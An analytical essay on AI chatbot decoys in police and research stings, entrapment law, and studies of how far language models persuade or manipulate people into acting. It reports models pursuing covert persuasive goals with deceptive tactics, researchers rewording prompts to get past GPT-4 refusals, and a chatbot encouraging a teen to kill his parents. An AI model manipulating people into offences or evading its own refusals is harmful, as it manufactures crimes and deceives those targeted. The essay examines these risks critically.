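# When AI decoys induce the offences they are deployed to detect

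## How a conversation can create the offence it reports

In a sting, someone who hides their purpose gives another person an opportunity to commit an offence under observation. The decoy is the one who talks to that person, a role police officers have long played themselves. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Deception Techniques and Tools*, a guide for police forces, describes officers who pose as street drug dealers and others who pose as pawnbrokers in fake shops to catch people who trade in stolen goods.

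Software can now act as a decoy too. An AI decoy is an invented persona whose messages come from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported that police departments near the US–Mexico border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2025 for personas that exchange messages with suspects. By August 2026, a company was offering such personas to departments across the country, according to Here & Now's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026). In *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child*, Cole (2026) described the arrest of a school maintenance worker who had tried to meet an AI persona that he took for a 15-year-old boy. Whoever deploys a decoy is its operator. Police forces, companies, charities, researchers and private citizens all run decoys. Some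 police officials told Watford (2026), in *As ‘child predator hunters’ go viral, states grapple with the risks*, that private citizens' stings can jeopardise criminal investigations.

A decoy who talks to someone about an offence may cause that person to commit it. The law deals with part of this problem through entrapment, a finding that state agents improperly caused an offence. Countries differ on the test for entrapment and on its legal consequences. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Entrapment* describes two elements of the American defence, inducement and a lack of predisposition. Inducement means that the decoy went beyond offering an opportunity and pressured or tempted the person. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Entrapment*, gives harassment, promises of reward and pleas based on friendship as examples. Predisposition means that the person was ready to commit the offence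 before the decoy made contact.

The legal defence of entrapment does not cover every offence that a decoy induces. McAdams (2005) notes in *The Political Economy of Entrapment* that American courts recognise no defence of private entrapment. A charity's decoy could therefore pester someone into an offence without giving that person a defence. The charity's report would mislead readers about who was offending beforehand as much as a report from a police decoy that had done the same.

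### Detection and manufacture

A classifier that scans messages people have already sent may flag the wrong ones, but it has no effect on what those people wrote. A decoy takes part in the conversation, so some of the evidence it collects is replies to its own messages. One product can do both. According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, Overwatch, the system that 404 Media investigated, first scans open social media for potential suspects and then adopts a persona. Once the persona sends a message, the evidence can include replies to it. McAdams makes a similar distinction for human agents between infiltrating a group to observe it and "proactive" operations, in which agents secretly manipulate what criminal opportunities people seem to have.

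Whether a decoy finds an offender or makes one depends on what the person would have done without it. Let p0 be the chance that this person commits an offence of this kind in a given period, say a year, without the decoy. Let p1 be the chance that they commit it during the encounter with the decoy. Reports detect offenders to the extent that they name people with a high p0, who were likely to offend anyway. An offence is manufactured when p1 is high only because of the decoy. McAdams finds the same comparison in most writing on entrapment and calls it the "external offense principle", which holds that the state should not punish someone for an act in a sting that they do not commit outside stings.

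*The Law of Police Entrapment* (Levanon, 2016) gives the expected number of offences in a year as N × P, where N is the number of opportunities a person meets and P is the chance that the person takes any one of them. Suppose that a man hears a genuine offer of stolen goods once every five years and accepts half of such offers. N is 0.2 a year and P is 0.5, so he commits an expected 0.1 offences a year, and p0, his chance of offending in a year without a decoy, is roughly one in ten. If a decoy makes him one ordinary offer, his chance of offending, p1, is 0.5. The extra opportunity alone has made p1 about five times p0, even though the decoy applied no pressure. If the decoy also induces him with a hard-luck story that raises P to 0.8, p1 rises to 0.8.

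By contrast, a dealer who hears fifty genuine offers a year and also accepts one in two is practically certain to offend at least once in the year, so p0 is close to 1, while p1 for a single ordinary offer is again 0.5. The two men are equally likely to say yes to the decoy, and a report of either man's yes would read the same. A more attractive offer can make things worse. Levanon notes that too strong an inducement may put a professional criminal on guard, and McAdams adds that police may make unrealistically attractive offers that only naive people who have committed no other offences accept.

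McAdams and Levanon disagree about whether to punish the man who hears an offer once in five years. McAdams calls people like him "probabilistic" offenders and sees some point in punishing them, because stopping ten people who each have an even chance of committing a crime prevents five crimes on average. If the law excused everyone who took a rare and tempting offer from an undercover agent, people would also learn that they could safely accept any such offer. Levanon doubts that the state can justify raising someone's chance of offending and then punishing the result. Courts tend to assume that a legitimate sting merely moves a crime to a place where police can watch it. Levanon argues that this divides people into those who would have offended and those who would not, although likelihood is continuous and 50% is not a meaningful threshold. It is hard to see why a sting should count as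 creating a crime if the target had a 40% chance of offending, but as only moving it if the chance was 60%.

Both arguments count against a yes-or-no label. The occasional buyer was already willing to accept ordinary offers, but the decoy supplied one that he probably would not have met otherwise that year. The clearest cases of manufacture are those where P itself was low until the decoy raised it.

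Nobody can observe p0 for one person. The person met the decoy, so the year without it never took place, and even that year would have shown only whether the person offended, not how likely they were to do so. Comparisons between groups can estimate an average, but that average may fit no particular member of the group. Past offending is the obvious substitute, but McAdams explains that proof of it is seldom available because police turn to stings when they lack proof of what a person does elsewhere. If they had that proof, they would hardly need the sting. Even a conviction can leave p0 unknown, as it did for Hemant Lakhani, a British clothing merchant who agreed to sell missiles to an agent posing as a terrorist. Lakhani failed for a year to obtain the weapons, until other undercover agents sold them to him. The US Attorney whose office had convicted him later admitted that he did not know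 whether Lakhani could ever have bought missiles on his own.

A low p0 does not make the person blameless. McAdams argues that an official who takes a bribe from an undercover officer acts with the same knowledge and under the same temptation as one who takes it from a genuine briber, whom we blame without hesitation. A high p0 also does not settle what someone would have chosen on the day. *The Possible World Defense* (2019), a post on the Blog of the APA, a site for philosophers, argues that presuming a person would offend anyway treats that person as incapable of responsible action. The probabilities bear on the narrower question of how much a report reveals about who was offending before the decoy arrived.

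### One sale in two versions

An invented example shows what a transcript can add when p0 is unavailable. Kit is an AI persona on a website for second-hand bicycles, and Daniel uses the site.

In the first version, Kit's operator posts an ordinary advertisement for a used bicycle. Daniel answers it and asks whether Kit ever gets stolen ones, saying he pays £150 each and resells them. Kit replies that a friend has one. Daniel writes, "Good, where do we meet?" and turns up with the money.

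In the second version, Kit writes to Daniel, who has posted a question about brakes. They chat for three weeks about repairs and then about the job Daniel has just lost. Kit mentions a friend who would take £150 for a stolen bicycle worth £1,500, and says Daniel could sell it and cover his rent. "No, that's not for me," Daniel writes. Four days later Kit tries again, saying that the price has come down to £80, that the friend is threatening Kit over a debt, and that Daniel would be doing Kit a favour. Daniel gives in and turns up with the money.

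In both cases, the operator could report that Daniel agreed to buy a bicycle he knew was stolen and that he brought cash. The cases differ in four facts about the conversation.

| Question | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Who made contact? | Daniel, by answering an advertisement | Kit |
| Who first raised the offence? | Daniel | Kit, after three weeks of friendly talk |
| Who proposed it? | Daniel, who named his price | Kit |
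| What happened after a refusal? | Daniel never refused | Kit came back with a lower price and a plea for help |

Raising the subject of an offence is different from proposing it, and different people may do each. If Daniel had joked that half the bicycles on the site must be stolen, and Kit had then offered him a stolen one, Kit would have proposed the offence even though Daniel raised the subject.

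In Levanon's terms, the answers about contact and about who raised the offence are mostly evidence of N, because a person who goes looking for stolen goods probably comes across plenty of them. The answers about the proposal and the refusal are mostly evidence of how the decoy affected P. Daniel's "no" is the closest either transcript comes to direct evidence of how he responded to such an offer before Kit applied pressure.

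American judges already ask some of these questions. *United States v. Mark Anthony Toney*, a federal appeal decision, lists five considerations that bear on predisposition, including whether the government first suggested the crime and whether the defendant showed a reluctance that only repeated inducement overcame. The other three are the defendant's character or reputation, whether there was a profit motive, and the nature of the inducement. The second version of Daniel's story also resembles the Supreme Court's first entrapment case, the Prohibition-era *Sorrells v. United States* (1932). *Rethinking Entrapment* (Colquitt, 2004) recounts that an agent visited Sorrells at home, claimed to be a fellow war veteran and asked him for half a gallon of whiskey as many as five times in about an hour. Sorrells said he did not "fool with whiskey", but eventually went out and got some.

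The four questions can mislead. An advertisement that hints at stolen goods is an approach by the decoy, even if the suspect sends the first message. A suspect's failure to refuse also proves little after long preparation by the decoy. Undercover agents sent Keith Jacobson letters for two years advocating a right to child pornography, and when they finally offered him some, he promptly ordered it. The Supreme Court still found too little evidence that he had been ready to do so before the government's letters began. According to *Entrapment*, a jury instruction on the website of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, prosecutors cannot prove predisposition by pointing to a willingness that the government itself "manufactured".

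### What changes when the decoy is software

Human decoys are expensive, which limits how hard they push. According to Colquitt, the informant in the Lakhani case held more than 150 conversations with one man over 21 months. McAdams identifies only two things that keep police from offering the greatest possible temptation: the time it takes and the risk that the target will see through an offer that is too good. An AI decoy largely removes the time constraint. It can keep up a friendship for months, answer at any hour, and return after every refusal, for little more than the price of running the model.

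Romance-baiting scams, in which a fraudster courts a victim for weeks before asking for money, have depended on large and often coerced workforces. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports interviews with 34 insiders, conducted from late 2024 into 2025, all of whom mentioned using AI in daily operations. The syndicates employ AI specialists to cut costs and expand. A police force that wants to befriend suspects at scale has much the same financial incentive to use AI.

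AI decoys could in principle put less pressure on people who refuse than police do. McAdams observes that when police have spent a month winning someone's trust and the person then refuses, they usually expect more from raising the temptation than from starting again with somebody new. If starting a new conversation takes almost no effort, the operator no longer has that reason to press on. But the operator also has no need to give up, since software can keep pursuing the reluctant person while it approaches a thousand others. Whether the decoy persists or stops depends on the operator's instructions to the model.

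Software can also run thousands of slow conversations at once, while a team of officers can sustain only a few dozen. As an operator contacts more people, more of those with a low p0 will receive an offer. Few of them may notice that they are talking to software. The chatbot in *The Imitation Game* (2025) passed for a genuine user in most cases, even though it was talking to suspected online criminals, who have good reason to be suspicious.

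A model can also push someone toward a crime without special training. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent may convince someone to commit a crime they otherwise would not, and that an agent with access to a payment card could pay them as well as persuade them. It supports this with a few incidents, including one in which a chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill his parents. These incidents show that models sometimes encourage crimes, but not how often anyone acts on the encouragement.

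An AI decoy has a clear advantage over a human informant because its conversations are written down. Amy Lively, a recovering addict in Washington State, sold cocaine to an undercover officer at the request of an informant whom she had met at a support meeting and later moved in with. She testified that he had raised the idea and pestered her about it every day for two weeks. He testified that she had proposed it and had needed no pestering. Because their accounts conflicted, the question went to the jury, which rejected her entrapment defence. If the informant had been a chatbot, every request and refusal would have been in timestamped text, and the court could have looked up who proposed the sale. That holds only if the operator keeps every message on every channel, along with the instructions the model was following at the time.

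## AI decoys that police, charities and researchers have used

In the police stings with the fullest public accounts, an officer played the decoy and software supplied only the face. Other operators have let software handle more of the conversation, or have bought products whose sellers say the software can do so. The software's share of the conversation affects how anyone could answer the four questions about who made contact, who raised the offence, who proposed it and what happened after a refusal. An officer who suggested a meeting can explain why in court, but if a chatbot suggested it, the explanation has to come from its instructions and the people who wrote them.

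### Human officers with artificial faces

According to an FBI affidavit, McKailey Scott, a task force officer in Livonia, Michigan, opened an account on the dating app Taimi under the name Caleb. The profile had an AI-generated picture of a teenage-looking boy and gave no age. Only the picture was artificial, as Scott played Caleb in the chat with the school maintenance worker who tried to meet him. Cole's October 2026 report, which drew on the affidavit, calls Caleb an "AI persona".

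The man wrote first, and the two moved to WhatsApp. Within minutes he asked how old Caleb was. Scott answered 15, and the man said he was interested. Over the following days he planned to drive to Caleb on his day off, believing the boy's parents would be out. Police arrested him when he got out of his car. CBS News' *Chicago-area man arrested after attempting to meet up with 15-year-old* dates the first messages to 23 September and reports a federal charge of travel with intent to engage in illicit sexual conduct.

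Software played a larger part in identifying the man. Scott ran images of the man's face through Clearview AI, a facial recognition service, and checked the man's phone number in a commercial database. Police then tracked his car with Flock, a network of licence-plate cameras. These tools gave police information about him without sending him any messages, so they raise questions about privacy but not about inducing an offence.

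The man's contact with Caleb is weak evidence that he was looking for a child, because the app is for dating and the profile gave no age, so he may have taken Caleb for a young adult. What he wrote after learning the age is much stronger evidence. Cole does not report who first suggested meeting. The story about absent parents presumably came from Scott, since Caleb had no parents, and it would have made a visit seem safer. It matters whether Scott volunteered the story or was answering a question.

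This account comes from the officer who ran the sting. Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026), a summary of Cole's article, points out that an affidavit contains allegations, not findings, and that the Livonia police did not respond to a request for comment. Cole reports that the man asked to speak to Scott two hours after police booked him, and then admitted everything. His admission supports the affidavit's account of what he did, but only the messages could settle who proposed the meeting.

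Police in Connecticut have used AI to make an officer look younger on video. Cole describes a 24-year-old man who solicited an undercover officer, who had used "age regression technology" to appear as a 14-year-old. The man faces charges of enticing a minor and of attempting to commit risk of injury to a child. By August 2026, a police trade site was asking its readers whether agencies should embrace the technique, in *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026).

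A video call used to be a reasonable way to check who was on the other end of a chat, so a convincing fake makes almost any offer easier to believe. Image tools also let the operator choose how old the decoy looks. A face that could pass for 20 will attract people who were not looking for a child. Some of them may carry on after learning the decoy's supposed age, and the reports about them will look the same as reports about people who went looking for children.

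A platform's own software can affect who meets a decoy. Investigators in New Mexico set up a fake Snapchat account with AI-generated images of children. According to Cole, the state sued the company in 2024, alleging that Snapchat's recommendations had connected the account with others whose names openly referred to child abuse. When a recommendation system connects the accounts, the first message is a poor guide to who sought out whom. The account names are better evidence, since their owners presumably chose them before the decoy appeared.

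In 2025, investigators used AI images to catch a 45-year-old man distributing child sexual abuse material, and Cole reports that he has since received a 12-year federal prison sentence. Private "predator hunters" could use the same tools just as easily as police.

### Sweetie, from animated figure to chatbot

Charities have used artificial children for more than a decade. Terre des Hommes, a Dutch children's rights organisation, created a computer-generated child called Sweetie in 2013 and used her to talk to men online. Cole counts her among the earliest examples of the method. People working for the charity conducted the first version's chats, posing as Sweetie, while a later version, Sweetie 2.0, used a chatbot.

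The change from human decoys to chatbots affects all four questions. A human can wait for the other person to raise the offence and stop if they hesitate, but a chatbot needs instructions for both situations before its first conversation. Because those instructions apply in every chat, good ones protect everyone the chatbot talks to, including people a tired human might have pushed too hard, while bad ones do the same damage each time. For example, if the chatbot always mentions the offence in its third message, the operator will have no conversations that show how many people would have raised it themselves.

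### Overwatch

Massive Blue, a New York company, sells police a product called Overwatch, which it says "deploys lifelike virtual agents" to infiltrate and engage with criminal networks. In April 2025, 404 Media published findings from internal documents, contracts and communications that it had obtained through dozens of public records requests. The documents included a presentation that Massive Blue had made to the Texas Department of Public Safety. The company listed border security, school safety and human trafficking as uses for Overwatch.

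The personas in the company's material have detailed biographies. Criminal Legal News describes Jason, a bilingual 14-year-old of Ecuadorian descent who is "shy" and "has difficulty interacting with girls". A "Honeypot" persona is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen. She speaks the appropriate Arabic dialect and can use several social media apps as well as Signal, an encrypted messenger. Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online* also lists a pimp, escorts, a college protester and an "external recruiter for protests". Another is a "radicalized AI" that poses as a lonely, childless divorcee who likes baking and activism.

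A persona's biography does not determine whether it writes first or how it responds to a refusal, but some roles make a decoy more likely to propose an offence. A persona like Jason can wait for an adult to approach him, as Caleb did, but a recruiter's job is to ask people to do things. If a recruiter persona invited someone to an unlawful protest, the decoy would have made contact, raised the offence and proposed it. A lonely or romantically interested persona also has reasons to ask for favours, which could amount to inducement.

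The intended targets include people whom nobody suspects of a crime. 404 Media found "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists in the documents, alongside suspected drug and human traffickers. Protesting is generally legal, so a persona that befriends a protester begins with no offence to detect. It can collect intelligence about lawful activity, or it can keep talking until something illegal comes up. It then matters a great deal who raised the subject, and a persona posing as a radical has an obvious reason to raise it.

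Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract with Massive Blue that included round-the-clock monitoring, according to Liberty Nation. The state's Department of Public Safety paid for it from a grant for preventing human trafficking, although Massive Blue advertises much broader uses. Kevin Cavanaugh, then an elected county supervisor, asked the sheriff's chief deputy to explain the programme. The deputy answered, "I can't get into great detail because it's essentially trade secrets", and said he did not want to alert criminals.

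There is far less evidence of what Overwatch has done. 404 Media reported that it had led to no known arrests as of summer 2024. Criminal Legal News writes that the county's sheriff reported no arrests after six months of use at a cost of nearly half a million dollars, which is more than the contract price Liberty Nation gives. The sheriff's office was following a lead in an arson case at the time.

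A lack of arrests has several possible explanations. The personas may have contacted nobody, or they may have contacted thousands of people who all declined to do anything illegal. The second result would suggest that the personas either put little pressure on people or chose poor targets. Police may also have used what the personas learned in ways that never led to an arrest. It is impossible to distinguish between these explanations without knowing how many people the personas approached.

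It is also unclear how often AI, rather than an officer, writes the messages. 404 Media describes AI-generated personas designed to interact with suspects over text messages and social media. *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans*, an opinion column in The Blaze, describes police posing as the personas to communicate with suspects. Both descriptions could be true if officers can take over a conversation that software began. A transcript would then need to show who or what wrote each message, or a court could mistake an officer's suggestion for text the AI generated.

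Mike McGraw, a co-founder of Massive Blue, declined to tell 404 Media how the product worked, which departments used it or whether it had led to arrests. The company said it wanted to bring criminals to justice and help trafficking victims, and that disclosing proprietary information could jeopardise investigations and endanger lives. That risk is a good reason to keep an active persona's name and picture secret. It may also justify some secrecy about the rules personas follow, since a suspect who knew that they always gave up after one refusal could refuse once as a test. But publishing the number of people contacted in a year seems unlikely to endanger anyone.

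AI decoys for police still seem to be on the market despite the early lack of results. In August 2026, Here & Now covered a company's offer of them to departments across the United States. The programme interviewed Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, but its written summary does not name the company. The summary presents the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly, as the main legal concern, and mentions no arrests or convictions. The offer also does not show that departments across the country use the decoys.

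### LURE

*The Imitation Game*, published in December 2025 by researchers mostly at Drexel University in Philadelphia, is the most detailed account of a decoy that wrote its own replies. It describes LURE, a system that used the language model GPT-4 to pose as a customer and talk to people who appeared to be selling sexual video chats on the messaging service Telegram. (The Livonia police unit that arrested the maintenance worker happens to use the same acronym.) The researchers call this trade a legal grey area in many countries. They chose it partly because criminals also use such chats to record customers and blackmail them.

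LURE first looked for sellers by sending search terms to Telegram's directory bots, which return links to channels. A language model suggested synonyms to widen the search. Starting from a small set of channels, the system followed links from one channel to another. It collected each channel's pinned posts and latest 1,000 messages, and ChatGPT judged whether the channel was likely to be offering such services. People decided the borderline cases, including those where ChatGPT declined to answer. The system then recorded which accounts had posted the relevant messages. The researchers identified 120 suspected sellers from 98 groups and channels.

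The first message was usually "Hi, how much do your services cost?" It named no service, so the seller had to say what they were selling. If the seller replied, GPT-4 took over, with instructions to act as a curious but casual customer, keep its messages short and move towards a transaction. Sellers often sent prices and payment codes as pictures, so the system also extracted text from images. A conversation ended once the seller disclosed a way to pay or stopped responding. The median conversation lasted three rounds of messages, which leaves little time for a friendship like the one Kit built with Daniel.

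Before each message went out, a researcher checked that it would not insult or harm the seller. The team also handled refusals in the opposite way to Kit, by ending conversations with sellers who seemed unwilling or uncomfortable.

The researchers replaced words that might make GPT-4 decline to answer, turning "nude chat" into "chat", and when it declined anyway, they reworded the prompt and tried up to three more times. This is fairly harmless for a question about prices, but in a sting over a more serious crime, the same workaround could get past a safeguard that would have kept the model from proposing the crime.

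The sellers LURE contacted had already advertised to strangers, so making the first contact doesn't necessarily put it closer to manufacture than the Livonia sting. Someone who advertises in public channels probably gets plenty of enquiries, so one more adds little to N, the number of opportunities in Levanon's formula. Ordinary customers also ask the price, so a decoy asking it should hardly change P, the chance that the seller accepts. Most importantly, the advertisements predated the decoy's messages, and would still be evidence that the accounts were offering the service even if every chat had disappeared.

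An advertisement shows only that a seller is willing to sell what it offers. If the chatbot had asked a seller for secret recordings of other customers, the advertisement would have been little evidence of whether that seller was already making them. Similarly, a payment code shows only that someone was ready to take money. The researchers call the sellers cybercriminals, but they bought nothing, so they never found out whether any of them would have cheated or blackmailed a customer.

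Talking to sellers revealed some things that their advertisements might not have. One seller told the chatbot to download an app called Mugua Video, which looked like a streaming service but also promoted gambling and rewarded users for recruiting others. Because the seller brought up the app, this is better evidence of how the business worked than if the chatbot had suggested it and the seller had agreed.

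The success rate depends on which sellers count as approached. The researchers write in the introduction that they engaged 53 of the 120 suspected sellers, but in the results they write that they started conversations with all 120 and confirmed 53 as active. Of those 53, 15 never replied, eight broke off early and 30 disclosed at least one way to pay. The researchers report a success rate of 57%, which is the 30 as a share of the 53. It would be 79% if they counted only the 38 who replied, and 25% if they counted all 120. A police force that reported its results this loosely could make the same operation appear to have caught a quarter of its targets or more than three-quarters.

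The researchers also assume that the chatbot passed for a human in the 30 cases, which is plausible, but a seller who suspected a bot would have lost little by sending it a payment code. None of the eight who broke off the conversation said they had recognised a bot, so the researchers' explanation for those failures is also a guess.

Reading each message limited the study to just over 50 conversations. The researchers eventually aim to flood criminal markets with bots that waste sellers' time, and nobody could review that many messages so closely. This review makes LURE reassuring, but it is one of the first safeguards a large deployment would have to weaken. Time-wasting bots may do little harm without it if they only ask about advertised services. A police force that dropped it would let a model determine how hard to push people towards arrest in thousands of private conversations.

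### What operators have not published

LURE includes the main instructions given to GPT-4, so readers can at least see what the chatbot was told to do. Massive Blue has not explained how its personas work, even to journalists who asked. Its slides include the personas' ages, hobbies and family histories, but it would be more important to know when a persona may mention a crime, what it may offer and how it should respond to "no".

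Transcripts are even scarcer. The researchers anonymised their data and deleted all of it after the experiment, which protected the sellers' privacy but means that nobody can check how the conversations went. Police must keep a chat if they want to use it as evidence, although the rules on what they must disclose vary. For Overwatch, Criminal Legal News asks whether the logs are tamper-proof and whether detectives could leave messages out. It also asks whether police might treat a persona as a confidential informant and never mention that AI produced the lead. In that case, the defendant would not know to ask for the AI's instructions.

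For nearly every police use described here, there are no figures for how many people were approached and how many refused. LURE's figures come closest, but it is unclear how many sellers received a message, and the figures do not separate sellers who refused from those who lost interest or connection. The Livonia affidavit concerns one man who drove to the meeting. Other users of the app may have written to Caleb, learned that he was 15 and stopped replying. If so, their number would be the best evidence of how ordinary users responded to the decoy, but no one has reported it.

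## How far chatbots can move people to act, and to act wrongly

Experiments can measure how much a chatbot's messages change what people do, which operators' records cannot show without figures on refusals. Researchers randomly assign volunteers either to a chatbot instructed to persuade them or to a comparison group, then give everyone the same opportunity to act. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second act, the persuasive effect is 10 percentage points. Because both groups get the same opportunity, the effect is a change in Levanon's P, the probability of taking an opportunity, and not in N, the number of opportunities.

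### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons for the person to weigh. Manipulation gets around the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is separate from all of these because it forcibly narrows the person's options.

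The second bicycle story contains every kind of influence except coercion. Kit's claim that selling the bicycle would cover the rent was persuasion, because Daniel could check the sum himself. Kit's claim about a friend in debt was manipulation, because it was false and appealed to Daniel's sympathy. Threatening to spread a rumour about Daniel unless he bought the bicycle would have been coercion. The price cut is harder to classify because it changed the deal without affecting his reasoning, but it could still count as inducement in law.

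Strictly speaking, a decoy cannot practise rational persuasion, because it hides its goal. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, also treat a concealed aim as central to manipulation and contrast it with openly arguing for a position. On either account, a decoy that argues someone into an offence is manipulating them, even if each message sounds reasonable. A decoy that makes a plain offer and then waits deceives the person about who is making it, but puts little pressure on them to accept.

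### Signing petitions and giving money

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tried to get British adults to sign real petitions about subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support for a petition and then exchanged messages with a leading AI model for about seven minutes. The researchers told the model to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A comparison group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign by entering a name and email address on a separate page, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

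The persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 points in the first experiment, with 8,000 people, and by 19.7 points in the second, with 9,950. The second experiment used different instructions, some newer models and some different petitions, so the larger effect does not show that chatbots became more persuasive in the six months between the experiments.

The first experiment also measured what people did with money and effort. Those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot gave the petition's sponsor about 8p more of their bonus, and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with that charity when they could switch it to another. They could also click a screen up to 100 times to raise more. They averaged 2.3 more clicks than the comparison group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the petition on child poverty.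 The chatbots' effect was therefore least reliable on the one task that required sustained effort, and many crimes require much more effort than that task did.

The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. Having people form an "implementation intention", a concrete plan for when, where and how to act, raised signing by 21.2 points. "Commitment escalation" raised it by 20.6 points. In this strategy, the model leads someone through increasingly specific promises, from a value they share to a stated intention and then a pledge. Letting the model choose freely among all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

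A sting that ends in an arrest at a meeting needs the same kind of plan, because someone has to settle the day, the place and what to bring. If the decoy supplies these details, the planning may itself make the suspect more likely to go through with it, even if police see the details as logistics or as evidence of how serious the suspect is. A decoy that asks for a series of small assurances before the meeting ("you're not going to back out, are you?") may have the same effect.

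Even the least effective strategy, giving people facts about the issue, raised signing by 16.2 points. An operator who banned planning and promises but left the decoy free to argue might therefore keep most of the effect. The models also used different techniques from one conversation to the next, so a ban on named techniques would be hard to enforce by instructions alone.

### Changing minds and mobilising sympathisers

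Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions, on the assumption that a chatbot good at changing opinions will also be good at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of this in their petition experiments. The correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the factual strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures, which is evidence against the idea that action simply follows from a change of opinion.

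Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. Someone who already strongly opposes facial recognition cannot become much more opposed, but may never have signed anything about it. The researchers compare this with the distinction in politics between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters.

A decoy may most easily mobilise people who find an offence attractive or justified but have never committed it. One example would be a man who resents a local company and sometimes jokes about damaging its vans. A decoy could get him to act without changing his opinion of the company, simply by suggesting a night and offering to keep watch. A report that he turned up with a hammer would be true, but his old jokes would make it look as though the decoy had detected an existing plan rather than prompted one. This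 does not settle whether courts should treat such latent sympathy as predisposition.

The comparison with petitions is limited. People who support a petition but have not signed it have probably never come across it or have not got round to it. The man with the grudge may have held back for years because he thinks vandalism is wrong or fears being caught. The petition experiments tested only whether a prompt can overcome inertia, and a prompt that does so may still fail to change a settled decision.

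The gap between opinion and action also makes it difficult to choose a safe model for a decoy. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared how well seven models changed political views in surveys with 19,145 people, and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. But the petition experiments did not find a link between changing people's opinions and getting them to act, so an operator could not rely on a model that changes few opinions to put little pressure on suspects.

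### AI against debaters and fundraisers

A human officer can also talk people into things, so it matters whether software is any better at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes without being told which it was, and then rated their agreement again.

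The human persuaders were 56 debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a second round, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The table gives the AI's lead over each group, in points on the agreement scale.

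| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The result in the last row explains much of the rest. The AI normally replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

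False claims also seemed to contribute to persuasion, since the total number of claims predicted it better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was false, which is reason to doubt that the target of a decoy would see through an invented story.

The slowed AI lost its lead but still changed opinions about as much as the coached debaters, who moved people 9.7 points further than a neutral chat did. The slowed version is also more realistic for an undercover persona, because few people would believe that a 15-year-old was sending 300 well-organised words within a second of every question. LURE's instructions already told GPT-4 to keep its messages short. A decoy that passes for human therefore lacks most of the speed advantage even without regulation, but it still has roughly the skill of a trained debater,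 and an operator can use it in thousands of chats at once. A safeguard that limits message rate would have to be stricter than human speed to remove that remaining persuasive ability.

The researchers also tested the limit only on opinions. It seems to work by reducing the number of facts the AI can include, and facts were the weakest of the eight strategies for getting petitions signed. A short message such as "Friday at 8, bring cash" contains no argument. Slowing a decoy down may therefore reduce its ability to get people to act much less than its ability to change their opinions.

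To test whether AI could move people to act, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus after the conversation and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The AI's lead came more from the size of gifts than from the number of givers, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. In a sting, the share who act is the relevant figure, because someone who agrees to even a small drug sale has already committed the offence.

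These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate. A decoy's effect only has to last until the meeting. But the petition and donation experiments measured what people did within minutes, while the man in Livonia had days to think before he got into his car. Such a delay gives a person time to drop the idea, unless the decoy keeps writing.

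### A covert goal without manipulative tactics

An operator might hope to solve the problem by forbidding manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues tested something close to this in nine studies using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements.

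About a third of them talked to a model that was given a covert goal, such as winning their support for the policy, and told to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. Another third talked to a model that was given the covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to invent facts or deceive. The rest read cards with arguments slanted towards one side. This is a tougher comparison than a chat about recycling, because the cards were also written to persuade.

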